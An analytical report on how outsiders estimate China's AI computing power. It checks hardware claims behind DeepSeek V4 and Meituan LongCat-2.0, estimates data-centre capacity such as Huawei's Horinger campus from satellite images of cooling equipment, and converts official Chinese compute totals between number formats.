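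"Some of the training" could mean several things. Pre-training on 33 trillion tokens keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks. In reinforcement learning, a developer can divide the text generation among independent copies of the model, much as it would to serve users, and it can generate synthetic data in a similar way. A company could use Huawei's Ascend chips for both and truthfully say they helped train its model, even if it did all the pre-training on Nvidia hardware.

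Ascend chips can be used to train models as well as to run them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how an outside team used them to continue V4-Flash's pre-training on documents about operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Continued pre-training includes the backward pass and the traffic between experts that make training hard. But the team started from weights that DeepSeek had already trained, so this doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used.

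The timing makes it unlikely that DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on the 16,000 Ascend 950s. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days for a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 16,000 would need about 62 days for V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Huawei planned to ship its first 950s in the first quarter of 2026, and DeepSeek still had to do the post-training before releasing the preview on 24 April. DeepSeek could have used older Ascends, but the 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit format DeepSeek trains in.

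Cunningham calculates that the 16,000 chips could handle DeepSeek's current traffic, estimated at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and much of its post-training. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Ascends for some later stages, though it has not confirmed this.

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

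Meituan made a much stronger claim on 30 June 2026, when it said it had trained LongCat-2.0 from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, says the full training run took place on "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large groups of specialized AI chips with fast links between them. It doesn't give the number of chips or their maker.

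LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion per token on average. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the rule from the previous section gives:

6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about the same as V4-Pro and three times V3. To estimate how long the run took, Cunningham had to identify the chip. Meituan had said its accelerators had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes and that memory was the main bottleneck. The Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes and the 950 series at least 112, so Cunningham ruled out both and settled on the Ascend 910B, which has 64, or a similar Chinese chip.

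Cunningham then assumed 30% utilization, which Huawei had reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends. Failures, restarts and communication delays also take up time, so the chips might make progress for only 40% to 75% of the run. The result was about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. The total is the same if each 910B has a peak of 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the top of its published range, and the chips make progress 57% of the time. The lowest published speed and lowest share of productive time give 69 days, and the highest values give 26.

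Meituan's own figures fit this estimate. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* ("Trained entirely on Chinese chips: Meituan releases its trillion-parameter model LongCat-2.0") (杨, 2026) reports that the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily. At that rate, 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering notes, says the run took more than a month. These figures support the estimate only modestly, because Cunningham's assumptions also allow a run about twice as long.

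Meituan has not published the exact duration of the training run, the failure rate or how much time it lost to recovery. 杨 reports that Meituan's engineers cut daily failures by more than 70% and raised utilization 1.5-fold, but without the starting values, these figures can't be converted into a failure rate or an MFU. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives more detail about an earlier Meituan model, which was trained on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, with the system available 98.48% of the time.

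### Checking a hardware claim

The simplest test is whether the stated chips, time and tokens are consistent. An early version of LongCat-2.0's model card gives the pre-training total as "millions of accelerator-hours", while i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* gives it as millions of accelerator-days. Even running nonstop at peak speed, one 910B would need about 7 million hours for 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and Cunningham's estimate equals about 41 million hours. Days are therefore almost certainly the right unit, and anyone who took "hours" literally could underestimate the amount of hardware several times over.

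Memory and network details can narrow down the type of chip, but they are easy to misread. The 910C combines two processors in one package, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. If Meituan counted each processor as an accelerator, its remark about memory would fit the 910C after all. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that outside developers inferred that the chip was a 910C partly from this 64-gigabyte figure, though neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed this.

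The network also suggests 910Cs. Meituan's superpods hold up to 48 machines, and 48 machines with eight 910Cs each make 384, the number in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. 杨 also says that Meituan worked on faults in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. The processing speed suggests that Meituan wasn't counting whole 910Cs, because 50,000 of them at 30% utilization would process about 3.4 trillion tokens a day, more than three times the minimum Meituan reported. 910Cs with each half counted as a chip therefore look at least as likely as Cunningham's 910Bs. The estimated length of the run would barely change, but the cluster would contain 25,000 packaged chips instead of 50,000, which matters when adding it to a national total.

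A run also has to fit between the chips' delivery and the model's release. GMT8 Press, citing a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, says that Meituan released a preview of LongCat-2.0 on the same day as V4. A run of more than a month would have had to start by mid-March. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950s could have been ready by then only if Huawei had delivered almost all of the chips at the start of its planned shipping quarter.

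Most of these claims lack independent confirmation. Tabbit notes that Meituan's model card and engineering notes agree, but the same team published both on the same day. Developers used LongCat-2.0 under another name before its release, and i-SCOOP puts its traffic at about 10 trillion tokens a month. This use is good evidence that the model works, but users can't tell which chips trained it. Stronger evidence would come from the chip supplier, the operator of the data center or another company that repeated such a run on the same hardware. The site could also provide evidence, because a cluster that size would require substantial power and cooling equipment. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends in CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 megawatts, so 25,000 would need about 36.

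## What satellite images show about Chinese data centers

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so an AI data center that draws tens of megawatts needs large cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that this makes big sites hard to hide. From satellite images of the cooling equipment, analysts can estimate how much electricity a site's computers could draw, and then how many chips that electricity could run. The electricity estimate is fairly reliable, but the chip estimate depends on knowing which chips are inside, which the images can't show.

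### From fans to chips

Analysts first need a data center's rough location. Epoch AI's researchers get leads from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then search the area on free satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

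Warehouses and factories can look like data centers from above, so the researchers look for a combination of features: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators beside the building, and a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid. Free images show land clearing and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

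Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a unit's type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans to predict how much heat it can remove. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

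The next step converts cooling into IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is somewhat more than 1 because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for other operators, gives the power of the whole facility. The formula would give about 175 megawatts or more for the Omaha building, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 megawatts for each building on the site. Epoch AI must have made a further allowance there, perhaps for spare cooling towers.

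The number of chips follows from the IT power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads account for the processors, memory, networking and other equipment that AI chips need. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, so a 1,000-watt chip needs 1,740 watts of IT power. The researchers then convert the number of chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). Companies rarely disclose which chips a building holds, so the researchers usually infer the type from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.

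Where they could compare the cooling model with another figure, such as a known chip count, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because they had tuned it on the same reference data. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Estimates based on product specifications can be off by up to a factor of two, since the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator sets it.

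Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for towers that evaporate water, and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. That figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, which exposed the mistake, but an error of a factor of two might have gone unnoticed.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

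Huawei is building a large AI campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a condensed version of an Epoch AI report of 6 November, describes it as one of China's largest data centers by AI compute. Satellite images show that developers demolished villages to make room. The campus has three zones, and only the western and southern ones have enough cooling for AI. The table lists construction dates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), with running totals for the buildings in operation.

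| Date | What happened | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins after an official ceremony | 0 | 0 |
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 lacks some cooling towers | 0 | 0 |
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 running | 42 | 19,000 |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapor above Building 1; a crane over Building 4 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 running | 87 | 41,000 |
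| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 running | 170 | 81,000 |
| 22 December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 running | 216 | 104,000 |
| 17 February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 running | 351 | 141,000 |

A finished building may stand empty for months, so the researchers looked for signs of use. Satellite cameras record different colors an instant apart, so moving fan blades leave colored smears in the image. These smears appeared on some cooling towers at Buildings 1, 4 and 5. Building 4 also had cars parked in front. The vapor above Building 1 is another sign of use, and it also suggests that the towers evaporate water, which makes a mistake like the one at Fairwater less likely.

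None of these signs shows how heavily the computers are being used. A building with only a few fans spinning could be full or still filling up. The start dates are approximate because Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the campus. Building 1 could have started at any time between late February and early June 2025.

A local government announcement reported a "completion acceptance filing" for Building 2 around 23 September 2026 and called it a critical step toward operation. Images from August had already shown little construction activity there. Epoch AI got its precise December date by treating the filing as the end of construction and allowing three more months to install the servers.

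The 170 megawatts for August is based on both the cooling equipment and a reported occupancy rate, the share of server racks in use, which Epoch AI applied to every building. Cottier and Bye put the campus's capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts. The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* ("China has the energy but not the chips"), attributes that capacity to four buildings, three of them in operation. The corresponding figure in the table is 216 megawatts, about 76% of 286, because it includes the occupancy rate.

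That rate covers the whole Horinger New Area, a development zone with many other occupants. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* lists China Telecom and China Mobile there, along with data centers that several national banks were planning. Huawei's AI buildings could easily be fuller or emptier than the average. The three running buildings would draw about 224 megawatts and hold about 107,000 H100e if every rack were in use.

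Applying the factor of 1.4 to the 170 megawatts gives a range of about 121 to 238 megawatts, or 58,000 to 113,000 H100e with the same chips. The error could be larger if the assumed occupancy rate is wrong for these buildings.

Xataka reports that the researchers also checked their estimate of 286 megawatts against the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). The substation also has to power the cooling, so at the usual overheads it could supply only about 217 to 253 megawatts of computing equipment. The generator figure may understate the site's peak demand, because operators sometimes install less backup power than they would need to cover it. Both checks suggest that 286 megawatts is, if anything, a little high.

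The chip count is more plausible. Xataka reports about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including its share of other equipment. That is close to the 1.4 kilowatts implied by Cunningham's power estimate for Huawei's CloudMatrix systems. Building 1 alone, with 19,000 H100e, could hold roughly the 25,000 packaged 910Cs that Meituan may have used for LongCat-2.0.

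Epoch AI also estimates the campus's cost at $6.4 billion. It got this figure by multiplying the campus's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, the rate it uses for every site in the world, so the figure adds no evidence about the campus's size.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e. The factor of 1.4 widens the estimate of Horinger's share to between 5% and 10%, and full racks at the top of the power range would raise it to about 13%. Horinger is therefore much smaller than Colossus 2 even allowing for any plausible error in the cooling model. The comparison covers only one Chinese site, however, and Horinger may not remain Huawei's largest for long. According to Xataka, the company's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, should reach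 about 151,000 H100e in December 2027.

### The effect of the assumed chip

Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt. The Omaha site has 840, with 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts. The images show how much power each site has, but not why these ratios differ. The difference comes from the chips that the researchers believe each company installed. The table shows what each building adds to its site, calculated from Epoch AI's running totals for Horinger and Omaha.

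| Building | In operation | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| Omaha 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| Omaha 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| Omaha 5 | July 2028 (estimate) | 79 | 401,000 | 5,080 |
| Horinger 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | 450 |
| Horinger 5 | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 | 480 |
| Horinger 6 | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 | 37,000 | 270 |

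Omaha's first and third buildings have the same IT power, but the third is estimated to have almost three times as much compute because it opened two years later, when Google had better chips. If Horinger had the chips assumed for Omaha's third building, its 170 megawatts would amount to about 240,000 H100e, three times the published estimate. An error in the chip type can therefore change the compute estimate much more than an error in the power.

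The risk of misidentifying the chips is modest at Horinger, because Huawei owns the campus and makes its own chips. Cottier and Bye also found Huawei documentation describing "hypernode" servers, which the company designed mainly for training and running large models. Elsewhere in China, it is harder to infer the chips from the owner. A ByteDance or Alibaba site could hold H20s, Ascends or smuggled B200s, and a B200 has more than sixteen times the computing power of an H20, measured in H100 equivalents.

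The projection for Horinger's Building 6 shows another weakness. Epoch AI expects the building to hold Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, yet estimates that it will have little more than half the compute per megawatt of the buildings with 910Cs. A newer chip would normally be more efficient. Huawei may have used the extra power for faster memory, which H100e doesn't measure. The 910C's factor may also be too high, since it is based on an assumed 8-bit speed.

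### Why Chinese sites are harder to find and measure

Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites out of eighty-six and attributes the low number to the limits of what outsiders can verify from open sources. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China. The gap is larger than these figures suggest, because Epoch AI (2026) accepts smaller sites outside the United States to balance its coverage.

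The database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, and 44% by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Coverage of China is almost certainly much lower. Even if all three Chinese sites were as large as Horinger, they would hold only about 14% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates for the country. Doubling the compute of the known Chinese sites because the database covers about half of the world's AI compute would therefore give far too low a total for China.

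Chinese data centers are hard to identify and assess in satellite images partly because their substations are often enclosed in plain rectangular buildings, recognizable only by the cables coming out. American substations are usually in open yards, where analysts can use the visible equipment to recognize a data center and check its power.

In the United States, an operator with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may list the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Such documents are harder to find online for sites in other countries. Epoch AI used regulatory filings for Omaha, while the Horinger estimate relies on images, company statements and assumptions about chips. Chinese tenders, some of which give planned chip counts for Xinjiang, partly make up for the missing permits.

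Smaller sites are hard to find in any country. Epoch AI notes that data centers below 100 megawatts can add up to a significant amount of power. They may make up much of China's stock, because companies were building there before the big new campuses, and in more places. Sinocities found most existing data centers in or near the large eastern cities, while government policy directs new investment to ten clusters across the country, some in remote regions such as Ningxia and Gansu. These figures include ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. An AI cluster on a few floors of an older city building would be nearly impossible to identify from above.

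Analysts may not know who will use even a large, well-publicized campus. The wind-turbine maker Envision is building one called Galaxy at Ulanqab, east of Horinger. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, reporting on a visit by SemiAnalysis in September 2026, says the campus will serve two internet companies but doesn't name them. Without knowing who they are, analysts can't infer which chips they would install.

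The capacity is also unclear. Tom's Hardware gives 120 megawatts for the part that Envision has built and up to 800 megawatts of IT power by the end of 2027. Lebanon24's account of an Al Jazeera investigation, *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* ("The Chinese Stargate: a giant AI complex goes up in 15 months"), gives nearly 200 megawatts for the first phase and more than 2,000 planned in total. The lower figures may count only computing equipment and the higher ones the whole facility, but the usual overheads are too small to explain the full difference. Al Jazeera's satellite images do establish the timing. The site was farmland and a small village in July 2025, and the first phase was in service about 15 months later.

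The cooling model could also be hard to apply to Galaxy, because its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop and the campus has no conventional central chiller plant. Before using it, analysts would have to work out what kind of equipment removes heat from the site.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

AI compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the summary of their argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, it is hard to tell from images how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they consume.

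The Federation of American Scientists says ordinary satellite images can't show chips but can test companies' claims about construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The best example is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but the opening, originally planned by the third quarter of 2025, was also delayed to December 2026.

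The report's other example is the power supply at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had published a figure of 150 megawatts for one substation. The images showed a second substation of similar size, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility later confirmed that figure. The cooling method gave a much wider range for the site, roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's imagery project, so the report isn't an outside assessment of the method.

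The evidence from Horinger partly supports Heim and Pilz. They were right about chip type and consumption. Everything known about the chips there comes from Huawei's documents and estimates of its sales, and the images show only what the cooling could handle, so researchers had to borrow an occupancy rate to estimate actual use. But Heim and Pilz seem too pessimistic about capacity, which analysts can now estimate closely enough to rule out many claims. Images can also set a firm upper limit on what a site contains. In August 2026 nobody had started work on Horinger's planned Building 3, so it held no chips.

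The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings are too generic and their features vary by company and country. In China, images are therefore much more useful for checking reported sites than for showing how many remain unreported.

### Thermal and radar images

Thermal cameras, which record heat instead of reflected sunlight, could help outsiders judge how much a data center is actually used. The London company SatVu published a thermal image of a Bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows where heat escapes and how much, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu told Payload, a space-industry news site, that such images can show when a data center first comes online, perhaps before the owner announces it. Its cameras also work at night,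 and DataCentreNews UK reports that a future group of satellites could pass over the same place up to 20 times a day. SatVu sells these images, so its claims need independent testing.

The satellite that took the Texas image has since failed, but SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. At that resolution, a 5.5-meter fan is less than two pixels wide, so analysts would still need ordinary images to count the fans, but they could see which rows of cooling towers were warm. Repeated thermal images of Horinger might show whether the racks in Building 5 are filling up and whether 76% is a reasonable assumption. To estimate megawatts from heat, analysts would have to calibrate the images against sites with known power consumption and correct for weather. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones at some data centers, but foreign researchers would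 struggle to fly drones over a Chinese one.

The Federation of American Scientists also suggests research into radar satellites, which send out their own signals and can record the ground at night or through cloud. They could help analysts follow construction in places such as Gui'an, a data-center cluster in the cloudy southwest, where ordinary cameras may go weeks without a clear view. Radar records shape and surface, so it could date a new building but couldn't measure its heat.

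## Chinese tenders, approvals and official compute totals

An approval or a tender may name the chip that a data center's owner wants to install, which satellite images don't show. The Chinese government publishes national totals for AI computing capacity, but many announcements leave out the number format, and the choice of format can change the figure thirtyfold.

### What a document commits its author to

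An investment approval shows that a local government has allowed a project of a certain size, but the investor can still build less, build later or drop the plan. A tender is somewhat stronger evidence because a buyer has specified equipment and asked for bids, but the buyer can cancel it and the winning supplier may fail to deliver. A local completion notice, such as the one for Building 2 at Horinger, covers the building and doesn't show that servers have been installed.

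Listed companies risk penalties for false statements in their filings, but a company that announces a purchase and later abandons it may not have made a false statement. Stock-market prospectuses are the best of these documents for measuring past sales, because auditors have checked the accounts. Analysts use prospectuses mainly to count the chips that Chinese designers have shipped.

Some of this material has become harder to access. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that Chinese websites have been redacted or replaced with malware after public reports cited them. It also notes that US sanctions often followed announcements of new Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the international ranking of supercomputers. The researchers found fewer new Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022 but more again for 2024, so outsiders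 could still find some information. Many announcements that remain public omit the type and number of chips, or give one total for a zone with several data centers.

### The planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai

In July 2025 Bloomberg published the best-known investigation based on such documents. Its reporters examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. They found plans for 39 data centers in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, which would together hold more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Nvidia couldn't legally sell either chip to China at the time.

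Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that a single state-owned site in Yiwu, a desert county in Xinjiang, accounted for about 70% of the planned capacity (roughly 80,500 chips). The other 38 projects would average about 900 chips each. The energy company Nyocor planned one of the larger ones, with 625 servers of eight H100s each, 250 of them in the first phase.

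Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg also confirmed a data center was under construction outside the town of Yiwu. The headline's claim that China has secured the chips goes well beyond that evidence. The Decoder noted that the project documents didn't explain how anyone would obtain them.

People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg they hadn't known about the projects. They accepted that China had some restricted Nvidia hardware but doubted that any organized network could deliver more than 100,000 chips to one country, let alone one region. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had closer to 25,000 such chips. ChinaTalk later estimated that all smuggled chips totaled about 452,000 H100e, which makes it seem more plausible that over 100,000 chips could reach China, but no more likely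 that most of them would go to one desert county.

Nvidia replied that building data centers from unofficial or used parts was risky and impractical, and that it provided no support for restricted products, though neither point would stop someone from buying the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also denied there was evidence of diversion, while Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, treated smuggling as an established fact.

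The 115,000 chips therefore indicate demand and shouldn't be included in an estimate of China's stock. Counting planned chips can easily double a total. Worldwide, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* listed about 830,000 H100s and H200s in working systems and another 920,000 H100s in planned ones.

The Xinjiang government did claim a finished data center with 24,000 petaFLOP/s of capacity (1 petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). Tom's Hardware equates this to about 12,000 H100s, which is correct if the figure is for 8-bit operations. If it is for 16-bit operations, the format recent national statistics use, the equivalent is about 24,000 H100s. Even that is a fifth of what the 39 projects called for, and the data center may contain chips other than H100s.

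It is still unclear how many of the 39 centers have opened, or with what hardware. Satellite images could rule out a full installation at Yiwu, because 80,500 chips would need cooling equipment for about 114 megawatts of IT power, two-thirds of what Epoch AI estimated for Horinger in August 2026. The 114-megawatt figure is based on the H100's 700-watt draw, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* roughly doubles to allow for the rest of the computing equipment. Any H200s found at Yiwu would not necessarily have been smuggled, because Washington began licensing that chip for China in January 2026.

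### Converting the official national total

In June 2026 the National Data Administration, which oversees China's data policy and infrastructure, reported that the country had 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (1,590 exaFLOP/s) of "intelligent" computing capacity at the end of 2025. This means capacity for AI, chiefly on GPUs and other specialized chips. A ChinaTalk reader had already pointed out the same figure in an official speech, but quoted it without a number format. The table shows how much the missing format matters.

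| Assumed format | Peak speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | 1,590 exaFLOP/s in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit | 990 | 1.6 million |
| 32-bit | 67 | 24 million |

*报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* ("Report: China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second in the world"; Gao, 2026) shows which number format the total uses. The agency's report specifies FP16, or 16-bit numbers, so the total is about 1.6 million H100e. The 32-bit reading is implausible because it would give 24 million H100e, more than the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers had produced for the whole world.

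The 16-bit reading is also close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China, which is 13% higher and includes about 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips and 904,000 H100e of domestic ones. ChinaTalk started from sales and smuggling estimates rather than government statistics, so the agreement is evidence for both figures, though some of it may be luck. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for smuggled chips alone runs from 193,500 to 1.345 million H100e, and the official figure could include older chips that ChinaTalk left out and miss clusters that their owners keep secret.

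The conversion is still uncertain because the published figure doesn't specify whether it refers to dense or sparse speed. If data centers reported sparse speeds, their capacity in H100e would be half as large.

### The change from 32-bit to 16-bit figures

Older official figures used a different format. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set out its definition in MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023):

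Compute = general-purpose compute + intelligent compute + supercomputing

The plan measures all three in FLOP/s without naming a number format, but one of its examples implies 32-bit (FP32). It equates 1 exaFLOP/s with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, each of which has a peak of about 0.1 exaFLOP/s in 64-bit format. Five of them reach 1 exaFLOP/s only in 32-bit format, where speed is roughly double. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) ("Digital China Development Report 2024") confirms this, giving a total of 280 exaFLOP/s in FP32 for the end of 2024. MIIT classed 90 exaFLOP/s of that as intelligent computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025).

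Six months later the ministry put intelligent capacity at 788 exaFLOP/s, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) ("2025 China Computing Power Conference"). The almost ninefold increase appears to come mostly from a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit format rather than from new hardware. The market research firm IDC had put the end-2024 figure at 725 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit format, about eight times the ministry's 90. A mixed stock of chips would produce roughly that ratio, because an H100 is some 15 times faster in 16-bit than in 32-bit format and an H20 only about 3.4 times.

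The change of format can make growth look much larger than it was. The 2023 plan aimed for 300 exaFLOP/s by 2025, 35% of it intelligent computing, or 105 exaFLOP/s. The figure reported for 2025 was 1,590, about fifteen times that target, but the two numbers are in different units.

The table gives the later figures alongside the old one.

| Date | Source of the figure | Intelligent compute (exaFLOP/s) | Format | H100e |
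|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | MIIT | 90 | 32-bit | Not comparable |
| End of 2024 | IDC | 725 | 16-bit | 0.73 million |
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | 16-bit (implied) | 0.80 million |
| End of 2025 | IDC (implied) | 1,371 | 16-bit | 1.39 million |
| End of 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 16-bit | 1.61 million |
| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 16-bit | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 16-bit (implied) | 2.43 million |
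| September 2026 | Not named | 2,592 | Probably 16-bit | 2.62 million |

Xinhua (2026) gives the 2,185 exaFLOP/s in FP16 and describes it as a rise of 177% in a year. That matches the increase from the June 2025 figure of 788, which must therefore also be in FP16. The September figure comes from the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) ("China will increase its AI computing capacity to 10,000 exaflops").

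Chinese official bodies give somewhat different figures. Internet Info Agency (2026) attributes a figure of 2,400 exaFLOP/s to the director of the National Institute of Data Development, which is 10% above the ministry's figure for the same date. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports an IDC forecast of 2,576.5 exaFLOP/s for 2026, which implies 1,371 for 2025, compared with the official 1,590. In February 2025, as Gu reported, IDC had expected only 1,037 for that year. IDC prepares these reports with Inspur, a Chinese server maker with an interest in growing demand, so they aren't a fully independent check either.

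### What the total includes

The official total measures capacity, and the government could directly monitor only part of that capacity when the total was compiled. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* ("China has built more than 100,000 high-quality datasets"), reported that a new national platform could monitor 857,000 petaFLOP/s in late December 2025. If that figure uses the same format as the national total, it is 54% of the total. The rest presumably came from reports by operators and local governments, some of which have reasons to inflate their figures. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reported that the platform covered 1,129 facilities but could assign work to only 110,000 petaFLOP/s, about 7% of the total. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), MIIT announced in September 2026 that it had achieved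 coordinated monitoring nationwide, which may make later totals more reliable.

Installed capacity can also sit idle. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a utilization rate of 71.4%, but the figure covers computing facilities of every kind, so it can't be applied to AI chips alone. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* ("Research report on AI computing infrastructure", 2025), from the state research institute CAICT, found large differences in how heavily AI centers were used and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned investors as needing improvement. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* ("China expects to quadruple its AI computing capacity by 2030") reports idle data centers in the program to move computing work to western China.

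As with national totals, outsiders often have to work out which number format a provincial total uses. Guizhou, in the southwest, announced more than 150 exaFLOP/s for 2025, nearly triple its 2024 figure, but China Daily (2026) doesn't give the format. We can roughly test the possibilities against the province's investment in computing facilities that year, which was about $3.1 billion. An increase of 100 exaFLOP/s would be about 1.5 million H100e in 32-bit format, at an implausibly low $2,100 each. In 16-bit format it would be about 100,000 H100e at a believable $31,000 each.

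### How much of China's compute appears in public lists

Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who had doubted the value of satellite images, built the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* with two other researchers. They combined automated web searches with existing lists, including the Top500, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The paper omits the Chinese search method and any details that would identify individual Chinese clusters, because the researchers feared that the source pages would disappear if they named them. Readers therefore can't check the Chinese entries themselves, though other researchers can ask for the method.

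The researchers compared their Chinese total with IDC's to see how much they had missed. Their dataset covered 14% of IDC's total for China's 16-bit capacity in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Its coverage of large AI clusters may be somewhat higher, since IDC also counts systems too small for the dataset. In March 2025 the dataset's minimum size was about 2,000 H100 equivalents, which would have excluded most of the 38 smaller projects in Bloomberg's investigation even if every chip had arrived.

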